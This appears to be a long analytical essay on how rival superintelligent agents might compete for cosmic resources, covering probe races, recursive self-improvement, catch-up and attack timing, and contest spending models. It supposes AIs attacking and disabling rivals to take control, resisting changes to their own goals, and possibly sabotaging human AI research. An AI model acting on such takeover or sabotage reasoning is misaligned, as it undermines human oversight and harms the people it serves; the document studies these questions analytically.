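An agent that wants territory for some further purpose can wait to pursue it until the race for territory is over. In 2012, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that such an agent therefore need not lose much by competing. He imagined two neighbouring advanced civilisations that start settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible, and their settlements contain either little happiness or more misery than happiness.

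Shulman thought the Locusts and the Eudaimonians would be almost equally competitive, though the Eudaimonians could do little if the Locusts' single-mindedness let them take nearly everything. The Eudaimonians could expand at close to maximum speed until they reached the most distant galaxies available, and only then turn to creating good lives. A could likewise put off computing digits of pi, and B could put off making paperclips.

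### How much a later purpose slows a probe

Any self-replicating probe needs an AI, star maps and a large technical library. Shulman guessed that these might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions about what to do after the race might add a billionth to that, whether they spelled out the final goal or just told the probe to obey orders that travel behind the frontier. Since the rest of the probe could weigh far more than its data, he thought the instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind the Locusts over 10 billion light-years.

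The missing 0.01 light-years is less than four days' travel. Shulman expected chance events, such as collisions and nearby supernovas, to matter much more.

Armstrong and Sandberg's storage figures lead to a similar answer. DNA holds about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, so a library of 100 exabytes would weigh a little under a gram. A billionth of it would weigh a little under a nanogram, or about one part in 34 billion of their 30-gram payload. At 0.99*c*, a small change in mass has little effect on speed, so with the same launch energy, adding that mass would slow the probe by about half a trillionth. A's instructions could be shorter still, since a very short program can calculate pi.

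Even a tiny speed penalty can matter if the rivals start close together. Suppose their homes are *d* light-years apart and one side is slower by a small fraction *ε*. If both launch at once and the expansion of the universe is ignored, the slower side arrives first only within a sphere about *d*/*ε* light-years across that includes its home. Shulman's civilisations start ten light-years apart, so a penalty of a trillionth gives a sphere ten trillion light-years across. This sphere covers about half of the reachable universe, so the two sides get nearly equal shares.

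If B were a Locust with bases eight light-minutes from A's, the sphere would be only about 15 million light-years across. B would reach almost every galaxy first, though by less than a week. A could offset that lead by launching a week earlier. Even without an earlier launch, A would still win about half the galaxies if the speeds of individual probes varied by much more than a trillionth. So Shulman's conclusion can hold for neighbours in one solar system, but it then depends on timing and chance.

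### How finite space limits selection

Shulman accepted that if unclaimed resources went on forever, any speed penalty would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians. After a trillion trillion light-years, a penalty of a trillionth would put the Eudaimonians a trillion light-years behind. But cosmic expansion limits how far either side can travel to some billions of light-years, which limits how long selection can favour the faster side.

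A limit on distance can still allow many generations. If each generation travelled 60 light-years, as in the earlier frontier example, settlers would need about 170 million generations to cover 10 billion light-years. The waste in Hanson's 1998 model comes from selection over many such generations.

Armstrong and Sandberg answer him by arguing that colonization needs few generations of probes. Apart from the risk of collisions, they say, the farthest galaxies are as easy to reach as the nearest, because a probe only has to coast for longer. Each probe that arrives can build a swarm and launch it directly at the surrounding stars, so two or three generations are enough to reach nearly every star. In the extreme case, at most two steps separate the original culture from any of its colonies. They conclude that there is "no tendency to waste resources" and that a central authority could control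 the project more easily.

To see how much this weakens selection, suppose one settler in a million has a wasteful strategy that gives it 1 percent more successful descendants per generation than the rest. After three generations, wasteful settlers are still about one in a million. They need nearly 1,400 generations to become half the population.

However, Armstrong and Sandberg's argument doesn't fully support their conclusion. With few generations, selection can't gradually turn thrifty settlers into wasteful ones, but A and B could decide to race before either launched anything. Armstrong and Sandberg's count of probes per galaxy allows for losses to dust, but not for a rival aiming at the same galaxy. Thicker dust than they assume could also force settlers to make shorter trips, which would restore some of the generations that Hanson's model requires.

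### Whether the purpose would survive the journey

An agent's purpose would have to last billions of years without changing. Shulman thought this would be much easier for machines than for living things, because a machine can compare several copies of its instructions and correct any errors.

A probe could correct errors in its instructions by carrying several copies and using the majority value for each bit. Suppose the instructions take up 100 gigabytes, or 800 billion bits, and one bit in a million changes at random during a trip. A single copy would arrive with about 800,000 errors. With three copies, two or three errors would remain on average. With five, the chance of even one error would be about eight in a million, and with seven, about three in a hundred billion. At the density of DNA, all seven copies would weigh only a few nanograms.

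A probe's goal could change even without copying errors, because the probe might interpret its instructions differently as it learned more. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that an agent that cares less about such drift saves the resources its rivals use to prevent it. He also suspects that selection might favour agents that come to value growth for its own sake. A commenter on Shulman's argument had a similar worry about mutants that did better at the frontier because they no longer cared about happiness. Such mutants would have little time to spread if there were only two or three generations.

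### Patience, and who would build such probes

Hanson largely agreed with Shulman in the comments. An agent that controlled a large share of the frontier at the start could control a large share of the unburned resources at the end. But it would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and wait to use each system for its own ends until that system was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. Hanson thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. A and B would presumably have the foresight, so in their case Hanson's reply mostly describes the strategy and is less of an objection to it.

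Hanson also pointed Shulman to his chapter's discussion of settlers who stay behind. Hanson writes there that the mix of settlers in a region long after the frontier has passed depends on each type's share of the frontier and on how many systems it left settlers at. Suppose the Eudaimonians and the Locusts each make up half the frontier. If the Eudaimonians leave settlers at one system in ten and the Locusts leave none, all the remaining settlers are Eudaimonians. Those settlers could also take over the systems that the Locusts abandoned, so the Locusts would lose territory because they had no interest in keeping it.

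The commenter who worried about mutants also asked why anyone would build probes to create happiness, since the builders would get nothing from it and pure replicators would be simpler. Shulman replied that the first launches would take a huge effort, and few people would rally around Locusts. He said probes with a further purpose could offer their builders defence, scientific information and resources from nearby systems. The commenter doubted that anyone could usefully send physical resources between stars. Shulman thought it was possible within our galaxy, on slow orbits that took many millions of years. An agent might send home the mass of Jupiter, using only a moderate part of it as fusion fuel. This dispute matters for human builders, who may want something back, but A would build the probes to serve its own goal and wouldn't need any other reward.

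The same commenter feared that if captured systems were hard to defend, their owners would have to use all their resources for attack and defence. Shulman thought the distances between stars would help defenders. He admitted that threats could spoil long-term plans, such as saving energy for trillions of years until the universe is colder and the same energy allows more computation. But an owner could still use its resources quickly instead.

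### When speed stops being worth the cost

To match the Locusts' speed, the Eudaimonians may have to use as many resources as the Locusts do. They could end up with half the universe but have used up most of that half to get it. Shulman therefore needed a reason for them to stop using resources this way.

Shulman gave examples of extreme waste. An agent could take apart whole solar systems to build rockets with a one-in-ten-trillion chance of reaching the frontier. It could also dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes whose observations would help the settlers at the front go a trillionth faster for a short time. Locusts left behind the frontier would do such things whenever doing so helped at all. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to do the same at first if the gain in speed was noticeable, because they would end up with more resources for good lives.

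But the Eudaimonians would have a stopping point. If burning one system gives them a chance *p* of winning *n* others that they would otherwise lose, it is worthwhile only when

*p* × *n* > 1.

At odds of one in ten trillion, the prize would have to be more than ten trillion systems, or about forty galaxies the size of ours. As the universe filled up, *n* would fall, and burning the last systems would win nothing. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians could cut back on wasteful increases in speed well before then.

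How much they saved would depend on when they cut back, and he gave no figure for this. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the inner half of the journey contains an eighth of the reachable universe, and burning everything there would still leave seven-eighths. Burning everything until nine-tenths of the way out would lose them 73 percent.

The speed of light also limits how long a system can help the frontier. Another commenter expected those who fell behind to do research, gather energy and send the results forward by laser. But a laser beam gains only slowly on a front moving at 0.99*c*, and because of cosmic expansion, a beam sent from more than about 165 million light-years behind would never catch up. After that point, even a Locust could not use the system in the race. The owner could still have well over a hundred million years before then to burn the system, which is plenty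 if it can take the star apart. If it can only collect starlight, a star like the Sun would give off less than 2 percent of its lifetime output in that time.

### Two kinds of loss

Suppose the reachable universe holds 100 units of resources, and A and B use up 10 of them in the race and get 45 each. A ends up with 55 units less than the total, because the race used up 10 and B turned 45 into paperclips, which are worthless to A but not to B. If they had split the resources evenly without racing, A would have had 50 units. It would have had all 100 only if B had never existed or had lost.

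Carlsmith thinks people too often confuse these two losses. When competition uses up resources that everyone would rather have kept, all the competitors have a reason to agree on limits. But such an agreement wouldn't make B's paperclips useful to A or prevent B from winning a larger share if B's goal gave it an advantage.

Shulman's argument is mostly about whether a goal can give such an advantage. It assumes that agents with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals, so their values don't put them at a disadvantage. Carlsmith, using Paul Christiano's term, calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. An agent that wants happy lives and one that wants paperclips can behave identically until they have captured their resources. A and B fit this description well, since each wants resources for later use.

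Carlsmith uses Locusts as his main example of how the assumption could fail. A Locust might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster, while an agent with plans for the galaxy would not. The Locust also wouldn't agree to stop, because it wants to burn resources. By the rule above, when *p* × *n* is below 1, each system the Locusts burned would win them less than one other system on average, but the Eudaimonians could still lose a lot if the Locusts burned everything they had.

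How much they could take this way depends on the physics of settling space, and Carlsmith says he is not an expert on that. He also admits that Locusts are a slightly unfair example, because he can choose an opponent with any possible goal, and a real contest might never produce one like that.

Some of his other examples don't require such unusual opponents. An agent that refused to lie, had to protect frail humans or acted cautiously could be at a disadvantage against one that didn't. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk suggested that a race to launch probes would hurt anyone who wanted more time to reflect.

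Carlsmith is not certain that a universe full of Locusts would be worthless. They would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep becoming more intelligent. If any intelligence that can reflect on itself is conscious, many of them might be conscious. Someone who values consciousness might see some value in a Locust galaxy, but A would still count it as a total loss because nobody there would be calculating pi.

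## How long a lead in self-improvement lasts

How long A could keep a research lead over B largely determines whether self-improvement or resource capture decides the contest. The length of that lead depends on whether research gets easier or harder as A improves, how fast B can copy A or protect itself, and whether A is willing to keep changing itself. Economists have begun to measure how better AI affects research, but only in present systems and companies.

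### Whether each gain makes the next one easier

A discovery makes the next one harder to find by using up one of the easier ideas, but it may also give researchers a better tool. Economists compare the two effects with an elasticity, which here is the percentage change in the rate of improvement that follows from a 1 percent change in the level of technology. This elasticity is the exponent *p* in the earlier growth equation, so A pulls away from B only if *p* is above 1.

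*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI development. It tracks algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing a developer needs to train a model to a given level. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below 1, and steady progress has needed more and more researchers. Past studies of AI algorithms also put it below 1 if they leave out any help from AI itself.

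Better algorithms also produce more capable models, which can help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this extra loop is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even if nobody adds human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. Even if AIs did all AI research, progress could still slow each year if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew quickly enough. I. J. Good was therefore wrong to think that an intelligence explosion must follow once machines can design better machines.

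Their condition is

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

The return to research, *r*, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1. They measure AI capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that *c*, the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (Euler's number), is 6.5. To meet the condition, *e*, the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of capability, would have to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

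Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. If each point raises research effort by 15 percent, seven points roughly triple that effort, which is the increase needed to triple efficiency again in the same time.

The gain per point so far seems to be smaller. In a survey, engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that Claude made them about four times as productive. There was no clear evidence of any gain in early 2025, and Anthropic's models have risen by 16 points since then. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, a seven-point rise less than doubles research effort, and each tripling takes longer than the last unless people keep adding researchers and chips. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

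However, the threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and estimates of that rate vary widely. The table uses four estimates they cite and keeps their other numbers unchanged.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research effort each point must add |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

Their calculation uses the threefold figure. The tenfold figure is Anson Ho's estimate for the whole development process, and if it is right, 9 percent per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The comparison between 9 and 15 is therefore weak evidence. The tenfold figure wouldn't prove that such acceleration has begun, though, because the 9 percent is doubtful and research effort may have grown faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running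 AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the co-authors call the calculation a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The gain per point is also probably rising. Anthropic compared its models' AI research decisions with those of human researchers. The 2025 models did better half the time, and a model tested in April 2026 did better 64 percent of the time. A superintelligent agent would be far outside the range of these measurements, so even a precise figure for today's models would be little help in predicting the last stages of a contest between A and B.

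B might not be able to tell from A's progress whether A was about to pull away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a "reproduction number" for AI research, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress becomes harder. Above 1, the effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. An AI can pass this point before its progress visibly speeds up, or progress quickly without ever passing it. To find out, B would have to look inside A's research process, which A would presumably try to prevent.

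Better data could at least settle what is happening now. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models. They also suggest a randomized trial to measure how much a slightly more capable model raises researchers' productivity.

### How a shortage of hardware ties research to resource capture

Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, which takes a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. If A had a million brilliant researchers but no more chips than before, most of them might spend their time waiting for results.

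Economists often describe this kind of shortage with a formula such as

*R* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where *R* is research effort, *K* is computing for experiments, *L* is research labour, and all three equal 1 today. A negative ρ means that a shortage of either input holds back the other. If labour becomes unlimited, its term falls to zero and *R* approaches 2^(−1/ρ) × *K*. The next table gives this limit with today's hardware.

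| ρ | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −1 | 2 times |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses ρ = −0.2 to set out the economists' argument. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. A year of research would still take only about twelve days, so this limit matters little if A needs only a few years' lead.

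Nobody has a good estimate of ρ. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu used data from 2014 to 2024 to try to estimate how easily labour can replace computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The 2026 paper, which they wrote with Cunningham, calls those findings inconclusive. A company could learn more by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, but that would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing or both.

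Under this formula, if A and B both have more researchers than they can use, their research effort is proportional to their computing power. If A had twice as many chips as B, it would do twice as much research, however clever B's researchers were, and capturing hardware would be the main way to improve faster. Better algorithms would weaken this limit if they let A run the same experiments on fewer chips. Better algorithms have often done this, though researchers may also need larger experiments as their models grow.

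Some algorithms also pay off only on a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals

min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the amount of training hardware. With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but any further improvement in the algorithms does nothing until *T* rises. Doubling the hardware would quadruple the ceiling.

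A could also run out of the kind of improvements it is good at finding. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing, and A can speed up only one of them. Even if that step needed no computing at all, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call a burst of progress that ends this way a growth spurt. B could close the gap by making the same improvements later, because A would have stopped at that point. They also think AI progress might speed up on tasks with easily checked answers, such as writing algorithms, before it speeds up elsewhere. A could then be far ahead in research but no better than B at running a mine or planning an attack.

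The shortage of hardware matters less if A can use its research to get more hardware. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine feedback within research with a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors makes growth explosive within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this if automation spreads quickly enough. So even a modest ability to build things could greatly affect how long A's research keeps accelerating, an effect that measuring software research alone would miss.

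### How quickly a rival catches up or protects itself

Suppose B is always three months behind A, and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. A's algorithms are then about 1.3 times as efficient as B's. If research became thirty times faster and B stayed three months behind, A's algorithms would be about 3,800 times as efficient. But if B also copied A's advances thirty times faster, it would be only three days behind, and the ratio would still be about 1.3.

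A record of how far AI companies trail one another is therefore weak evidence about A and B, unless it also shows what happens to the delay when research speeds up. Companies learn from rivals by hiring their staff, reading their papers and using their products, and they often buy chips from the same suppliers. The law also forbids them to destroy each other. A has no staff to hire away, need not publish or sell anything, and might attack B as soon as it could. But B might be much better than any company at breaking into A's computers or working out how a captured machine was built. Even if a different AI company took the lead every few months, A could lose its lead over B in a day or keep it long enough to win.

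The most useful evidence would be how many months followers take to match each new method a leader discovers. If that delay shrank as research accelerated, that would support the view that technology converges. If it stayed the same, each acceleration would give the leader a larger advantage. The test would have to include methods that companies kept secret, since A would have no reason to announce its own.

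B may not have to catch up at all, as long as it can defend itself in time. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine this in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. In their simplest model, B starts its development *L* days after A, and both take *T* days to become able to plan an attack or a defence. A then needs *a* days to prepare and carry out an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival, and B needs *d* days to set up a defence. A attacks on day *T* + *a*, and B's defence is ready on day *L* + *T* + *d*, so A wins if

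*a* < *L* + *d*.

B was 37 days behind in the earlier example of accelerating growth. If B needed ten days to set up a defence, A would win with any attack that took less than 47 days.

The result doesn't depend on *T*. This may not contradict Bostrom's view that the length of takeoff matters a great deal, because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein end takeoff when an AI can first plan an attack or a defence, which may happen well before it becomes superintelligent. Any self-improvement after that affects *a* and *d* instead. Extra factories would also affect them if they let the AI build weapons sooner. The model therefore gives self-improvement no advantage over resource capture, and an agent could use either to shorten its attack.

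A's chance of winning depends almost entirely on the values assumed for *L*, *a* and *d*. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show that someone who expects *L* to be months and *a* and *d* to be days might reasonably give A at least a 92 percent chance. But if *L* averages 15 days, *a* averages 30 and *d* averages 3, with only small variation, A's chance falls to about 0.3 percent. They offer both cases as illustrations, though they lean towards long lags and quick attacks.

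A has less reason to attack if it isn't sure that it is ahead. If B were secretly in the lead, A's attack would be more likely to fail, and A would be more likely to need a defence. A also has less reason to attack if it has more rivals, because it must beat all of them to end up alone. If it had a 92 percent chance of beating each of five rivals, and the results were independent, it would have only a 66 percent chance of beating all five. Its chance would probably be lower, since it would have to divide its forces.

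The model also leaves out much of what determines a lead's value. A could keep improving while B built its defence, so a defence that would stop A's current attack might fail against a later one. B could also shorten the lag by stealing A's designs. Tests of how fast AI systems can find and repair software flaws would help estimate *a* and *d* for attacks on computers, but physical attacks would need separate estimates.

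### Whether an agent would risk changing itself

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that any AI able to improve itself will do so. Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most such AIs would have very good reasons not to. He thinks an improved AI would threaten the original for the same reasons that advanced AI might threaten people. A highly capable system could have almost any goal, would find power useful for most goals and would be hard to align with the goals its maker intends. A would have these problems with its own successor.

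Copying the goal might not be enough. Suppose B cares only about paperclips that it makes itself. If B builds a more capable copy that cares only about the copy's own paperclips, B has created a competitor for metal. Salib expects AIs to have goals of this kind, because developers usually reward a system for what it does itself, not for what happens in the world at large.

B could instead train its successor on the same reward that produced B, but the successor might learn a different goal from it. In Salib's example, an AI that earned rewards by bending wire into paperclips has come to value the bending. Its smarter successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but the original sees it as a dangerous failure.

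Researchers saw something similar in a much simpler AI, which they trained to open chests with keys. The training places always had more chests than keys, and the AI was rewarded only for opening chests. When moved to places with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Salib takes this as evidence that AIs often learn to value something that merely accompanied the reward. To pass on its real goal, B would have to find it among the billions of numbers in its own network, which nobody yet knows how to do.

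An AI might improve itself anyway if it did not see the danger, or if it had already solved the alignment problem. Salib expects AIs to recognise the danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and solve alignment last. He points out that most people can understand the danger, but few can advance the state of the art in AI and none has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if AIs get to decide. The use of AI in research today doesn't refute him, because people decide what to improve. He leaves out systems that have no model of their own goals.

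One reply is that many improvements carry little risk. A could add faster processors and more memory, learn more about the world, or attach specialised programs for tasks such as calculation. It could make small changes one at a time and test each. It could also run extra copies of itself that shut down after finishing a task, before their goals had much time to drift. These improvements might make A clever enough to prove that larger ones were safe.

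Salib accepts that faster hardware is a relatively low-risk improvement. But he thinks A might have to do something as conspicuous as building a chip factory to get it, and that a mind running at a very different speed might develop new priorities. Keeping a backup would not fully protect A. If a change altered A's goal, the altered version would want to keep the new one. An unaltered copy could keep control of the backups, but it would also have to control a more capable successor, which is the problem A was trying to avoid.

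Still, the reply seems strong enough to cast doubt on a long plateau. The safest improvements mostly require more chips and energy, so A would put more effort into resource capture if it worried about its goal.

A could also solve alignment before making any large changes to itself. Salib's argument would then give it no reason to hold back, and whichever agent had learned to preserve its goal might take the lead, even if its rival had been better at improving itself. Salib thinks superhuman AIs would probably solve alignment before people did. His argument is therefore stronger for AIs of roughly human ability than for A and B, which are already superintelligent.

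Rivalry could push A to take the risk before it had solved the problem. *Self-improvement races*, a 2016 post by Caspar Oesterheld on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, starts from the fact that changes that probably work are easier to find than changes that certainly work. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it pursues a given goal. If A accepted only changes it could prove safe, while B accepted any that passed its tests, B would have more changes to choose from and could improve faster.

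To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a hasty agent beats a careful one nine times in ten, and two agents with the same policy are equally likely to win. Suppose also that a hasty winner has a 40 percent chance of having changed its goal through haste. The table gives the chance that A wins and keeps its original goal.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50% | 10% |
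| A is hasty | 54% | 30% |

A does better by being hasty whatever B does, and the same is true of B. If both are hasty, each has a 30 percent chance of getting what it wants instead of 50, and there is a 40 percent chance that neither goal survives.

The CLR post suggests that AIs could be more prone to this than human rivals. People in opposing countries still share many values, and might prefer an enemy's victory to a world run by an AI that nobody controls. A gains nothing from B's paperclips, so if it would otherwise be defeated, it loses little by risking its own goal. If A instead valued a win for B's original goal 60 percent as much as a win for its own, then with the numbers above it would do best to be careful when it expected B to be careful, and hasty when it expected B to be hasty.

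Salib thinks AIs might agree to hold back from improving themselves. They might be able to show each other their code, and the first few AIs capable of self-improvement would need agreement among fewer parties than the dozens of human laboratories do. They might also sabotage human research to stop people from building something more capable. But if even one agent is willing to take the risk and can improve fast enough, the others' caution will not prevent a race.

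Researchers could test part of this with present systems by training a model to pursue some goal, retraining it many times to make it more capable, and measuring how often the goal changed. They could also let a model choose between a large improvement that might alter its goal and a smaller one that would not, with and without a competitor. If goals usually survived the retraining, Salib's AIs would risk less by improving themselves. If models avoided the risky improvement without a competitor but accepted it with one, that would support Oesterheld's worry about races.

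## Whether spending more buys a larger share of space

Once A and B have no improvements left to make, each can still try to win territory by burning more of its resources. How much they would waste depends on how much territory the extra spending gains. Shulman's rule for when to stop burning systems also depends on this amount, which he did not estimate.

### How the dispute arose

The computer engineer Wei Dai and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed about whether spending more buys a larger share of space, in an online discussion that began with strategy-stealing. In his essay *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano imagines that humans control 99 percent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls the rest. He presents Jessica Taylor's argument that if the humans split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, by symmetry each group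 should end up with as much as the AI. Humans as a whole would then keep their 99 percent.

This treats the contest as a constant-sum game, in which the total to be divided is fixed. If the hundred parties used up half of the total while competing, humans could keep 99 percent of what remained and still lose half of what they might have had.

Greenblatt thought that once people had solved alignment, the contest for long-run resources would be close to constant-sum. Wei Dai doubted this because of Hanson's work on burning the commons. Greenblatt replied that an agent could send a huge number of probes at nearly the maximum speed using a very small fraction of its resources, so burning more resources would not help. He added that he had not looked into this seriously and might be completely wrong.

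Wei Dai first argued from relativity, quoting a language model's explanation that he said matched his own understanding. The energy a probe needs rises without limit as its speed approaches that of light, so settlers who want to arrive first would have to use almost all their resources. Another participant objected that once a probe's speed is 0.99…*c* with enough nines, adding another nine gives no meaningful advantage. Settlers also need time to slow down and gather energy, and by then the frontier would be far away.

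Wei Dai accepted the point about speed but said an agent could also send more colony ships, with warships to escort them. He also questioned whether anyone could launch directly across the universe. If the practical range were, for example, ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies, and settlers could turn a star's matter into energy quickly, colonies along the way would keep finding new targets to fight over.

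### Wei Dai's model

He illustrated this with a small model. A and B each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, and each galaxy is worth 1. If A spends *a* on the contest and B spends *b*, A ends up with

*U* = (0.5 − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The first part is what A keeps of the old galaxy. The second part is A's share of the new galaxy, which equals A's share of the spending.

A does best where the derivative of *U* with respect to *a* is zero, which means *b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. The two agents are in the same position, so *a* and *b* both equal 0.25. Each agent burns half its holdings, and together they burn a quarter of everything in the two galaxies. Each finishes with 0.75, but would have had 1 if they had split the second galaxy without a contest.

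Neither agent can do better by changing its own spending. If A cut its spending to 0.15, it would save 0.10, but its share of the new galaxy would fall from 0.5 to 0.375. If A raised its spending to 0.35, it would spend another 0.10, but its share would rise by only about 0.08.

A and B both burn resources in a single round even though they dislike it, so this waste doesn't depend on Locusts or on selection over many generations. However, the figure of a quarter comes from assuming that an agent's share of the territory equals its share of the spending, which is roughly what Greenblatt denies.

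Wei Dai mentioned two other reasons why the total might not be fixed, and thought they could turn out to be stronger. War could destroy some of what the agents are fighting over, and the value of resources might grow faster than their quantity. For example, the amount of waste entropy a black hole can absorb grows with the square of its mass. If A and B each made a black hole from half the available matter, the two together could absorb only half as much as a single black hole made from all of it. They could avoid this loss by agreeing to share one.

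### How responsive the shares are to spending

Economists have a standard way to vary Wei Dai's key assumption. They give A a share of

*a*ʳ/(*a*ʳ + *b*ʳ),

where the exponent *r* sets how strongly spending affects the result. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) describes the two best-known cases. With *r* = 1, the contest is a lottery of the kind the economist Gordon Tullock analysed in 1980, in which someone who buys a third of the tickets has a third of the chance. In an all-pay auction, which the formula approaches as *r* becomes very large, whoever spends most is certain to win and the losers still pay. If A spends twice as much as B, it gets 52 percent of the prize when *r* is 0.1, 67 percent when *r* is 1 and 80 percent when *r* is 2.

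When A and B are level, spending 1 percent more improves A's odds by *r* percent, which adds *r*/4 of a percentage point to its share. If A spends *a* and the prize is worth *V*, A gains 0.0025*rV* by spending another 0.01*a*. A stops raising its spending when these amounts are equal, at *a* = *rV*/4, so the two agents together waste *rV*/2 on the contest.

For *n* equal competitors, the payoffs given in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) imply total spending of

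*rV*(*n* − 1)/*n*,

up to a maximum of *V*. The table shows what share of the prize they burn if they can all afford it.

| *r* | 2 competitors | 3 competitors | 10 competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 33% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If *r* is 0.1 instead of 1, the loss in Wei Dai's model falls from 0.5 galaxies to 0.05, or 2.5 percent of the two galaxies. He and Greenblatt could therefore reach opposite conclusions just because they expect different values of *r*, even if they agree on the rest of the model. The number of competitors matters less, because with *r* at 1 or below, even an unlimited number of rivals would use up only twice as much as two.

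In the formula above, competitors spend the same percentage of the prize whether it is an asteroid or a galaxy, but other contest models behave differently. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyses a contest in which cost rises with the square of effort, and the percentage doubles when the prize doubles. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) examines one in which stronger competitive pressure raises spending at first and then lowers it, because the players start to choose at random and spend less on average. The formula is therefore a way to organise the question, but an estimate for A and B has to come from the physics of the race, in which speed and number of probes work quite differently from each other.

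### Spending on speed

An agent with a fixed stock of matter has to choose between more probes and faster ones. *Space races* works this out for an agent that can convert matter entirely into energy. If it makes a fraction *f* of its stock into probes and uses the rest to launch them, they travel at

*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²).

Putting half the stock into probes gives them a speed of 0.87*c*, a tenth gives 0.995*c*, and a hundredth gives 0.99995*c*. The fleet built from a hundredth of the stock has only a fiftieth as many probes as the one built from half.

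If A is slightly richer than B and can see what B is doing, A can copy B's fleet, add a little more energy to each probe and arrive first everywhere. A small difference in spending then decides the whole contest, so *r* is very large and the race resembles an all-pay auction. Wei Dai may have given up the argument about speed too easily, because an extra nine in a probe's speed (0.999c instead of 0.99c, for example) can decide who arrives first even if it adds almost no territory.

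Gas and dust destroy probes above a certain speed, which limits how much the agents spend on racing each other. Suppose the prize is worth *V* and each agent must spend *m* to launch its whole fleet at that top speed. If both do, each expects half the prize and ends up with *V*/2 − *m*. An agent that spends less arrives second everywhere and gets nothing. Both therefore spend *m* as long as it is less than *V*/2, and neither gains by spending more. Together they waste 2*m*, which could be a large or a tiny part of the prize.

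The energy needed to launch the probes looks tiny. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes, travelling at 0.8*c*, would need six hours of the Sun's total output, about 7 parts in 10¹⁴ of what it emits over its lifetime.

A race would push the speed higher, and faster probes need more fuel and protection. Suppose an agent sends 40 probes to each of 4.1 billion galaxies at 0.9999*c*, close to the speed at which even a thin probe would start to melt. Each probe brakes with a perfect rocket and weighs 240 kilograms afterward, instead of the 30 grams that Armstrong and Sandberg assumed. If a sixth of the sunlight goes into the probes' motion, as in their design, the launches use about 17 years of the Sun's full output, which is only about two billionths of what it gives off in its lifetime.

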